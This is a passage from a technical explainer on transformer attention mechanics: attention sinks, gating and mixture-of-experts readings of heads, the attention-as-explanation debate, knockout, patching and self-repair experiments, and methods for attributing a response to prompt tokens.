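A value this small can still matter when its weight is large. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of length 0.1, while the other tokens' values have length 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.08. If 999 other tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally, each contributes a vector of length 0.0002, and these vectors partly cancel when added. With a cosine similarity of 0.1 between them, about the median in the Llama and Mistral models, their sum has length 0.064,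 which is less than the first token's contribution. If a head instead puts the whole 0.2 on one relevant token, that token contributes a vector of length 0.2, and the first token matters less.

Measurements by Mudarisov and colleagues support this. The token that most often had the largest product of weight and value length was the first token in about 60% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and 51% of those of Gemma-7B. In the other three models, at least half of the heads had no such dominant token, because the largest product usually came from a token other than the first or the current one. The first token's value also pointed slightly away from the content values, with median cosines of −0.1 to −0.2, so it subtracts a little from what the content adds. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) similarly describes the sink's value as a bias shared by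 all positions in models that process sound and video as well as text.

Norm-weighted attention also misses part of a sink's effect. A sink with a value of zero scores zero on this measure, yet it shrinks the other tokens' contributions to the output, like the zero-valued prompt token in the earlier example. Deleting such a sink with a weight of 0.8 would make the head's output vector five times as long.

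### Heads as experts and the sink as a router

This shrinking effect is the basis of another mixture-of-experts interpretation, by Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. Let token 1 be the sink, with a value close to zero. The formula for the prompt share, with the sink in place of the prompt, then gives

$$h_i \approx (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}$$

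The sum is what the head would produce without the sink, and $1 - a_{i1}$ determines how much of it gets through. Write $Z_i$ for the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens except the sink. As with the prompt share, the factor then depends on the difference between two scores:

$$1 - a_{i1} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(s_{i1} - \log Z_i)} = \sigma(\log Z_i - s_{i1})$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The head opens when the other tokens' combined score, $\log Z_i$, is well above the sink's score, and closes when it is well below. In the running example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the output $(0.755, 0.335)$, and $\log Z_i$ is 2.41. A sink with a score of 4 takes 83% of the weight. The factor is $\sigma(-1.59) = 0.169$, and the output shrinks to $(0.128, 0.057)$.

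Fu and colleagues argue that an attention layer has the two things a mixture of experts needs: independent experts and a mechanism that routes between them. They treat the heads as the experts and the sink as the routing mechanism, because it gives every head a factor that varies with the input. In the hierarchical reading of Nguyen and colleagues, the head-level weights are fixed entries of the output projection. The sink adds an input-dependent factor at that level.

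| | Tokens as experts | Heads as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an expert | The value of one token | A head's average over all tokens except the sink |
| An expert's own weights | None | Its query, key, value and output matrices |
| Gate | A softmax over the tokens | A sigmoid factor for each head |
| Role of the sink | An almost idle expert | Part of the gate |
| Effect of adding a prompt | New experts | Changes in the experts' outputs and their gates |
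| Accuracy of the formula | Always exact | Exact only if the sink's value is zero |

Treating heads as experts and treating tokens as experts are two descriptions of the same computation, so the choice between them depends on the question. Asking what an expert specialises in makes sense for a head, which uses the same matrices for every text, but not for a token. Treating tokens as experts is more useful for working out how the weight within a head is divided between the prompt and the content.

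Heads also differ from the experts in an ordinary mixture because their gates are not normalized across heads. Each head has its own softmax, so the factors of 32 heads can sum to anything between 0 and 32, and all the heads in a layer can be open, or nearly closed, at the same time.

The approximation also fails in some heads. To test it, Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in every head of two Qwen3 models. The 14B model's average over nine benchmarks fell only from 66.91 to 65.90, but the 8B model's fell from 70.36 to 64.10, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42% to 50.27%. They call the loss negligible, which fits the 14B result but not the 8B one. When they zeroed the value only in heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.75, the 8B model's benchmark average was 70.38. The first token's value can thus be removed without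 loss in heads with a strong sink, but the model's performance depends on it in some of the others.

### Head collapse and load balancing

Fu and colleagues define a head's importance as the average of its factor over all tokens in a batch. On 500 mathematics problems, a few heads in each Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss model had high importance and many had very little. The imbalance was greater in larger models. In models that they trained themselves, the imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off. They call the imbalance head collapse, by analogy with sparse mixture layers in which the gate settles on the same few experts.

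The analogy is loose because experts in a sparse layer compete for tokens, while attention heads do not. Weaker feedback is still possible, since a nearly closed head has little effect on the output and so gets a weak training signal through its values.

A head with low average importance can still be useful. A head that opens fully at one token in fifty and stays closed elsewhere has an importance of 0.02, and the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B works roughly this way. Evidence suggests that many rarely open heads are expendable. Fu and colleagues cite studies that disabled more than a quarter of a model's heads without losing accuracy, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing heads that specialise in attending to the sink. But when Mudarisov and colleagues removed heads from Gemma 7B, they had to keep one first-layer head to avoid extreme damage.

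To even out the use of heads, Fu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda_{\text{aux}} \sum_{l} N_h \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of importance in layer } l}{\text{mean importance in layer } l}\right)^2$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of heads in a layer and $\lambda_{\text{aux}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. For two heads with importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the squared ratio is 0.64. It is zero if both are 0.5 or both are 0.1, so the penalty favors equal importances regardless of their size.

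They trained models of three sizes with and without the penalty, using standard attention, attention with a learned sink in the softmax denominator, and gated attention, which multiplies each head output by a sigmoid gate. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks without and then with the penalty:

| Attention | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.54 → 40.82 | 42.59 → 43.35 | 45.46 → 46.83 |
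| Learned sink | 40.31 → 41.11 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 46.35 → 46.50 |
| Gated | 40.43 → 41.35 | 42.69 → 43.98 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

All nine averages rose, by 0.15 to 1.40 points, but some of these gains depend on few questions. In the smallest standard model, 0.37 points of the 1.28-point gain came from a coding test on which it solved 16 of 164 problems instead of 10. The results also include no measure of variation between runs. The error in predicting held-out text, a steadier measure, also fell in all nine comparisons, though by less than 1%.

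The penalty probably helps, but this only indirectly supports the idea that heads are experts. In a standard model, equalising the heads' factors also changes how much weight goes to the sink, and that alone could improve training. Training with a penalty that lowered the average sink weight without equalising the heads would separate the two explanations.

Applying the penalty to finished models was harder. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with it, the dominant heads stayed as they were and nearly all the others rose to match them. They then exempted the most important heads in each layer from the penalty, much as DeepSeek's mixture layers keep some experts active for every token. Compared with fine-tuning without the penalty, this raised average scores across three models by 0.51 to 2.47 points on reasoning tasks and by 1.29 to 4.71 points on long texts. Individual results varied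 more, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on the question-answering task TriviaQA fell from 46.34 to 41.82.

Fu and colleagues also point out that a head may have several sinks. Punctuation can attract a lot of weight, for example, although it often gathers information from the preceding words and so is not always idle. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all tokens and parameters that absorb weight and contribute little, the factor becomes

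$$G_i = 1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} a_{ij}$$

One suggested way to find the members of $\mathcal{S}$ is to look for tokens with high attention weights and short value vectors. Importance scores based on the first token alone overstate how open some heads are.

### Learned sinks

Some newer models have a sink built in. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), the idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add 1 to the softmax denominator. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned version, with one trained number per head, and DeepSeek uses the same method in its V4 models. If $b$ is the trained number, the weight on token $j$ is

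$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_\ell \exp(s_{i\ell})}$$

The weights on the tokens can now all be close to zero. The learned sink is one more expert, with a fixed score $b$ and a value of zero, so the identity over tokens stays exact. The formula that treats heads as experts also becomes exact, with the factor $\sigma(\log Z_i - b)$, where $Z_i$ now includes every token.

A learned sink is less flexible than the first token because its score $b$ is the same at every position. The first token's score depends on the query, so a head can raise it at one position and lower it at another. The learned sink's share of the attention also shrinks as the text gets longer. In the running example, with $b = 4$, the factor rises from 0.169 for three tokens to 0.670 for thirty with the same mix of scores. Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss use a window of only 128 tokens, which limits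 this effect in those layers.

Learned sinks only partly replace the first token. Fu and colleagues show attention maps from models with learned sinks in which the first token no longer stands out, but note that it can still receive substantial weight in DeepSeek-V4. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b. It suggests this is because a learned sink has no value vector and so, unlike the first token, can't supply a bias. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink absorbed much of the weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design omits the learned sink.

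DeepSeek-V4 uses each compressed entry as both key and value, and normalises the entries before attention. This should make it hard for any entry to have a value near zero. If the first token's block still acts as an idle expert, the output projection $W_O$ probably shrinks the block's contribution, which is a good reason to include $W_O$ when measuring contributions.

### Gated attention

Gated attention gives the model an explicit way to close a head. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models that use it. Qiu and colleagues varied the gate in their 15-billion-parameter model, and measured the share of attention on the first token each time:

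| Gate | Average gate value | First token's share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for each number in each head output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the values instead of the head output | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the head output, but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the head output, but never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

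The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can close a head at one position and leave it open at another. A gate on the values depends on the token being read, so it can't close the head for one particular query. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't close the head at all, and the sink is then almost as strong as without a gate. These results are better evidence that sinks act as gates than the derivation by Fu and colleagues, because they show what happens to the sink when another part of the model can close the head.

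It also qualifies the argument that sinks are necessary to prevent too much mixing. Models can work without sinks, but the low gate values suggest that they still keep most head outputs small. Gated models also performed better when Qiu and colleagues extended them to longer texts. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the gated model scored 58.82 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.65 for the standard model. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal.

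A gated attention head computes the same mixture of experts as an ungated head, then multiplies the result by a gate value. The total weight on the tokens therefore equals the gate value instead of one. If each number in the head's output has its own gate, each number also has its own total weight.

### The weight left for a prompt

In the earlier example, the sink has a score of 4. If we add a prompt token with a score of 2 and the value $(0,2)$, the prompt token gets 0.10 of the attention, the content 0.15 and the sink 0.75. Without the sink, the prompt token's share was 0.40, but its weight relative to the content was the same.

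The prompt token's score also increases $Z_i$, so the head's factor rises from 0.169 to 0.253 and the head output changes from $(0.128, 0.057)$ to $(0.115, 0.253)$. In a head with a sink, including a learned one, a high-scoring prompt therefore raises the head's factor as well as changing what the head returns. In gated attention, the gate depends only on the vector at the query position, so a prompt can raise the gate only by changing that vector in earlier layers.

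Sinks also distort measurements of the prompt share. A system prompt usually comes first in the text, so the sink may be its first token. In the example, the prompt share would then be 0.85, but 0.75 of the total weight would go to the sink, which contributes almost nothing. Counting the sink separately leaves the prompt with 0.10 of the remaining 0.25, a share of 0.40.

A higher prompt share of softmax weight in a gated model than in a standard one is not evidence that the prompt has more influence. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the softmax weight on tokens after the first rose from about 53% to 95% with the most detailed gate. But that gate's values averaged 0.116, so roughly 11% of the weight reached the output projection, which can itself enlarge or shrink the result.

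## Experiments that remove or change tokens and attention

To test whether the model's answer would change without a particular prompt token, researchers delete the token or block attention to it, then run the model again. The weights and values inside a head do not show this. A token's average attention weight does not reliably predict the result. Weights from suitable heads predict it much better, but they can still miss tokens that affect the answer through other tokens.

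### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became dominant, many language models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Papers often presented the attention weights as showing which words had led to a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this claim on tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about news articles.

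They deleted each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the ranking of words by this change with their ranking by attention weight. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its average ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. τ was about 0.375 higher on average in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer.

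Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused this difference. The network's vector for one word can contain information from every other word, so the weight on that vector is not the weight on the word alone. The same is true of a transformer's token experts from the second layer on.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving the averaged vectors as they were. Very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and an alternative set emphasised "was", but the prediction was 0.01 with both. One exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where changing the weights did alter the prediction for patients who had the disease, probably because a few words are strong evidence for it.

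In any mixture that combines many experts into a single number, different weights can produce the same output. If three words shift a prediction by 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0, 1 and 0 produce 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text. A real model computes these weights with the same parameters for every text, so a fairer test is to train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They trained such models, although the weights differed less from the original model's than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, the alternative model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

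They then gave the weights from each model to a simple network that processes every word separately, to see whether the weights were useful there:

| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
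| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a different model on all four tasks, so they contain real information about which words matter. The rival's weights were much worse on three of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that making all the weights equal lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts, so those texts are a poor test of whether learned weights explain anything.

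Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention weights correlate only weakly with the effects of deleting words. The weights can be informative about words and still rank them poorly by how much the output changes when each one is removed. The rest of the disagreement is largely about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one.

These models had one attention layer, directly before the prediction. A large transformer can have thousands of heads, and its residual stream carries each token's vector past all of them. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied the question in small generative models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. At a distance of five tokens,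 the largest constant raised average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. This did not clearly affect the predictions of GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and it had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to get worse, but they tested it with only two random seeds.

The experiment shows that a general increase in attention to a class of tokens doesn't help, but not that attention weights are irrelevant. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain and not through the attention they receive, which is too strong because a token's vector can reach other positions only through attention. Their intervention raised the weights in every head at once, so benefits in some heads could have offset harm in others. The increase in attention is also surprisingly small, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies its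 exponential by 7.4, and they did not verify the increase at the longer distances where they looked for effects.

### Blocking attention between positions

Blocking attention is more precise than changing all the weights at once. To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$, an experimenter sets $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$, as the causal mask does for later tokens. This removes expert $j$ from the mixture at position $i$ and redistributes its weight among the other tokens. Token $j$ stays in the text, and other positions can still attend to it.

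This method is usually called *attention knockout*. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied it to GPT-2 and Mamba models answering questions about facts. Mamba models process text without softmax attention. In the later middle layers, blocking information flow from the subject of the sentence to the last token consistently made the correct answer less probable.

Blocking connections in one layer may have little effect because information can bypass that layer through the residual stream. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots, therefore blocks them in several neighbouring layers at once. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks them in four consecutive layers at a time, and adds controls that block other connections in the same layers. Without such controls, a drop in performance might only show that the model is sensitive to interference in general.

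The layer in which a token receives attention can matter more than the amount. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined trigger phrases that make a model switch to another language, and blocked attention to their tokens in different layers. Only layers 0 and 17 were critical. After attention had moved the trigger's information to other positions, the residual streams at those positions carried it, so attention to the trigger in the remaining layers would be a poor sign of its influence.

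That experiment set the stored keys and values of the trigger tokens to zero. Taken literally, this differs from blocking, because a zero key gives a score of 0 instead of $-\infty$. In the running example, with content scores of 2, 1 and 0, a token with a zero key and value would still receive 8% of the attention weight and shrink the head output by 8%.

Blocking all direct attention from one token to another can leave a model's answer unchanged. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that processes images and text had to give a letter from one of several panels in an image. A token naming a shape carried information about which panel to read, and the model gave its answer after a colon. When the researchers blocked attention from the colon to the shape token, the model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases. When they instead blocked attention from the tokens in between to the shape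 token, it kept its answer in 90.6%. The information travelled by both routes, and either was usually enough. When they blocked attention to the image at every position from the shape token up to the colon, the model kept its answer in 32.6% of cases.

### Patching weights and values

Activation patching replaces part of a computation instead of removing it. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a vector from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Copied vectors are usually closer than vectors of zeros to the inputs that later layers normally receive.

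In the mixture form, the gate (the attention weights) and the experts (the values) can be patched separately. Copying only the weights tests whether the difference between the prompts lies in where the head attends, while copying only the values tests whether it lies in what the attended tokens contribute. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a related intervention on the gate alone, giving every visible token the same weight in selected heads.

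The effects of the two patches are not additive. For example, the head with scores 2, 1 and 0 and values $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ outputs $(0.755, 0.335)$. Suppose a second prompt changes the scores to 0, 2 and 1, and the first value to $(2,0)$.

| Copied from the second run | First number in the head output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.755 | |
| Weights | 0.335 | −0.420 |
| Values | 1.421 | +0.665 |
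| Weights and values | 0.425 | −0.330 |

The separate changes add up to an increase of 0.245, but making them together lowers the output by 0.330. The new scores take most of the weight off the first token, so its larger value contributes little to the output. An experimenter who patches only the values could therefore get the direction of the combined effect wrong.

### Induction heads and effects across layers

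An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "Ada Smith met Ada", it attends from the second "Ada" to "Smith", the token that followed the first "Ada", and makes "Smith" more probable as the next token. To find such heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) then gives each head an induction score, which is equivalent to

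$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

This is the average weight from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence.

The head can't find "Smith" from the word "Smith" alone, because its query comes from "Ada". In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, a head in an earlier layer first attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of "Smith", this head writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream. Call that addition $u_j = W_O' W_V' x_{j-1}$, where the primes mark the earlier head's matrices. Leaving normalisation aside, the later head's score is

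$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The second term is large when the token before position $j$ matches the token at position $i$.

Suppose this term is 6 for "Smith" and all other terms are zero. With four visible tokens, "Smith" gets a weight of $403.4/406.4 = 0.993$, and the first "Ada" gets 0.0025. Deleting the first "Ada" removes the match, so the three remaining tokens get a weight of one third each, and the weight on "Smith" falls from 0.993 to one third. The formula for removing a token at fixed inputs incorrectly predicts that the head output will barely change, because the first "Ada" has so little weight.

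No single head's mixture shows this effect. In the later head, the first "Ada" is an expert with almost no weight, and it influences the output only by raising a different expert's score. Multiplying the two heads' attention weights along the path, as in a virtual attention head, also misses the effect, because that product tracks information passed through values, while here the information passes through a key and changes the gate.

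Disabling induction heads shows that models depend on them, and that the effect varies with the number disabled. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one induction head made little difference, but removing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the patterns in the test.

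Induction heads also explain only part of how models learn from examples in a prompt. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the head with the highest induction score in several small models, and then the feed-forward layer at the same depth. In Pythia-70M, removing the head lowered a measure of in-context copying by 1.41, and removing the feed-forward layer lowered it by 2.16. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a representation of the task. Some heads score highly on both measures, so when the study removed heads of one type, it left the top 2% of the other type in place. Across 19 language tasks, accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) again found that removing function-vector heads harmed learning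 from examples more than removing induction heads did, in all three kinds of model tested. In some of the models, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text.

The way experimenters remove a head can distort such results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to write the code fails to isolate one head, because it sets numbers to zero after the output projection has already mixed all the heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead sets the head output to zero before the projection, which leaves the softmax unchanged. With the correct method, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found five heads out of 144 whose removal did more damage than removing comparable heads, but no robust evidence that these five were specific to the task.

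### Predicting what deletion will do

Context attribution assigns each part of a prompt a number for its influence on the model's response. The most direct method deletes one part at a time and measures the fall in the log-probability of the original response:

$$d_j = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without part } j)$$

This requires an additional run for every part. The original run already produces the attention weights, so using them instead would take much less compute if they predicted $d_j$ well.

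Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that the usual average over all heads does not predict it reliably. It did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, for example. Their own method, AT2, gives each head a learned coefficient:

$$w_j = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(j)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(j)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to part $j$, averaged over the tokens of the response. AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 examples by blocking a random half of the prompt's parts 32 times in each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. The coefficients also worked on new texts, including datasets of a different kind. AT2 performed about as well as methods that need at least 32 additional runs for every response.

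Gate weights can therefore predict deletion effects if one knows which heads to use. Averaging across heads fails because it mixes useful heads with less useful ones. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini listed the lengths of a player's three field goals, one head attended to those three numbers in the prompt, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but more evenly spread across layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

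AT2 never uses the values. A head's coefficient can reflect how long its values typically are and how much later layers use them, but not how the value of one prompt token differs from that of another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include the values explicitly. For a single head, write $o_i$ for the head output after the output projection and $\tilde v_j$ for the projected value of token $j$. The contribution weight is

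$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

A token's contribution weight is negative if its value points against the output, and all tokens' contribution weights sum to one. In four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Ranking by attention weight alone was the least effective way to identify important tokens. Including the length of the value helped, and including its direction helped further.

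The experiments excluded attention sinks from the main test and zeroed values instead of deleting tokens. The difference between zeroing and deleting matters when interpreting contribution weights. Ignoring the output projection, a prompt token with an attention weight of 0.40 whose value equals the content's average has a contribution weight of 0.40, but deleting it would not change the head's output. Contribution weights describe how an existing output is made up and don't measure what the head would produce without the token.

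Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared deletion with an intervention on attention weights in four open reasoning models. They split each model's written reasoning on mathematics problems into steps and ranked earlier steps by their importance for each later one. To score a ranking, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability. A higher score means the top-ranked steps were more influential.

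| Ranking method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each step and rerun the whole model | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Mask each step and rerun the whole model | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Zero a step's attention weights in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The attention method scored only 35% to 47% as high as deletion. This result depends on more than the gate weights, because Wei and colleagues passed the changed head outputs through a short substitute for the remaining layers. Fine-tuning the substitute raised the score for DS-Qwen-14B to 111.4 but slightly lowered the scores for the other three models. The scoring also favours deletion because it involves deleting steps itself. The masking method in the second row, which they adapted from an earlier project called Thought Anchors, came much closer to deletion, so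 the main loss probably comes from considering one layer in isolation.

However, a deletion effect is not always the right standard. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose between given answers without writing any text first. Like AT2, its method predicts deletion effects from the attention weights of many heads. It also uses attention from positions just before the last token, which accounted for the largest part of its improvement over AT2. To test the method, the study used passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer. In 20 of 24 models, the method ranked one of these passages first more often than deletion itself did, even though it was trained only on deletion effects.

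Deleting a relevant passage does not reveal its relevance when another passage repeats the same evidence or when the model can answer without the text. The model may still attend to the passage in both cases, so ranking passages by attention is more useful for finding supporting evidence. The small effect of deletion still correctly shows that the answer depends little on that passage.

### Self-repair

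Removing part of a model may also have only a small effect because later parts respond to the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt while the model recalled facts. Another attention layer then changed its own output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach the network to compensate. McGrath and colleagues also found that some late feed-forward layers normally make the most probable token less probable.

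*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single heads. The direct effect of a head is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through any later layer. Self-repair is the difference between the total change in that score and the change in the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{logit}} - \Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

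If a head adds 3 to the score directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 1, self-repair is $-1 - (-3) = 2$. The paper measured self-repair in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and, for each head, averaged it over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. It also occurred in other model families.

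It even occurred for heads in the last layer, where no later attention or feed-forward layer can respond. The final normalisation could still cause it. Removing a large head output can shorten the residual stream vector, and dividing by the smaller length then enlarges everything else in it.

Self-repair differs from the redundancy in the experiment with shapes and letters, where a second route already carries the information in the ordinary run. In self-repair, another component changes what it does once the first is missing. Either can make a prompt token the model normally uses look unimportant when an experimenter blocks it, so a small effect is weaker evidence than a large one.

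### Why a head attends to a token

The mixture form gives the weight of each token but not the reason for it. Each score is computed from a query and a key, which both combine many kinds of information. Several recent methods split the score using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a reference to a quantity.

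Let $z_a$ be the strength of feature $a$ at the query position and $z'_b$ the strength of feature $b$ at the key position. In the formula given by *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the score is then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b z_a\, z'_b\, \frac{q_a \cdot k_b}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{bias terms}$$

where $q_a$ is the query that feature $a$ alone would produce and $k_b$ is the key that feature $b$ alone would produce. The formula is approximate because of normalisation, and because an autoencoder does not reproduce a vector perfectly.

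The same attention weight can have different causes. The prompt token in the running example has a score of 2 and a share of 0.40. Its score might come from a single pair of features that adds 2, or from one pair that adds 5 and another that subtracts 3. In the second case, removing the negative pair would raise the token's share to 0.93, which can't be predicted from the original weight alone.

Attention weights depend only on differences between scores, so a feature pair explains a token's weight only if it affects that token's score differently from other tokens' scores. Explaining why a head attends to an instruction and not to the text after it requires comparing their scores.

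Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this kind of explanation to attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. In the induction example, a complete explanation would identify a feature at "Smith" that represents "the previous word was Ada" and trace it back to the earlier head. This would show the influence of the first "Ada", which its gate weight does not reflect.

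*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a case where a model has to give the opposite of "large". The gate uses features for "large" and for opposites in one position's vector to match that position to a later query. The head then sends the representation of "large" from the same vector to the later position, and the expert (the head's value and output matrices) turns it into a representation of "small".

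*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that determine a token's attention score need not be the ones that matter for its value. For example, a prompt token could attract attention because it is in capital letters, but contribute its meaning to the output. The number of feature pairs also makes scores hard to interpret. With 50 active features at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms, and large positive and negative terms may nearly cancel.

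*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together under contrasting conditions, without using autoencoders. It finds small groups of directions in which a match between a query and a key produces a high attention score. In language models, some of these directions represent categories of meaning, and others help track which items in a text belong together.

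### Measuring the effect of one prompt token

A reader with access to a model's weights can test how well the gate weight of a particular prompt token predicts its effect:

1. Choose an outcome that can change gradually, such as the log-probability of the model's original answer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* recommends a continuous measure because accuracy can stay at its minimum or maximum and hide a change.

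2. Run the model normally. For each head and each later position, record the token's weight $\lambda_i$, its value $v_p$ and the head output $\tilde h_i$. The predicted change from removing the token in that head alone, after the output projection, is
$$\delta_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i}\, W_O\,(\tilde h_i - v_p)$$
Add these vectors over the heads of a layer before measuring their length, since changes from different heads may cancel.

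3. Block attention to the token from all later positions, in every head and layer, and measure the outcome again. Set the scores to $-\infty$ instead of setting the key or value to zero. Then repeat the test with only the answer's positions blocked, and with windows of a few layers.

4. Delete the token from the text and run the model once more. Deletion also moves the later tokens one position closer to the earlier ones, so the result can differ from complete blocking. If the token is the first in the text, deleting it also makes another token the likely attention sink.

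5. Repeat the measurements for other prompt tokens, including some with similar weights, and on several prompts. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted changes and the measured ones. Anyone who selects particular heads because they predict well should test them on prompts that played no part in the selection.

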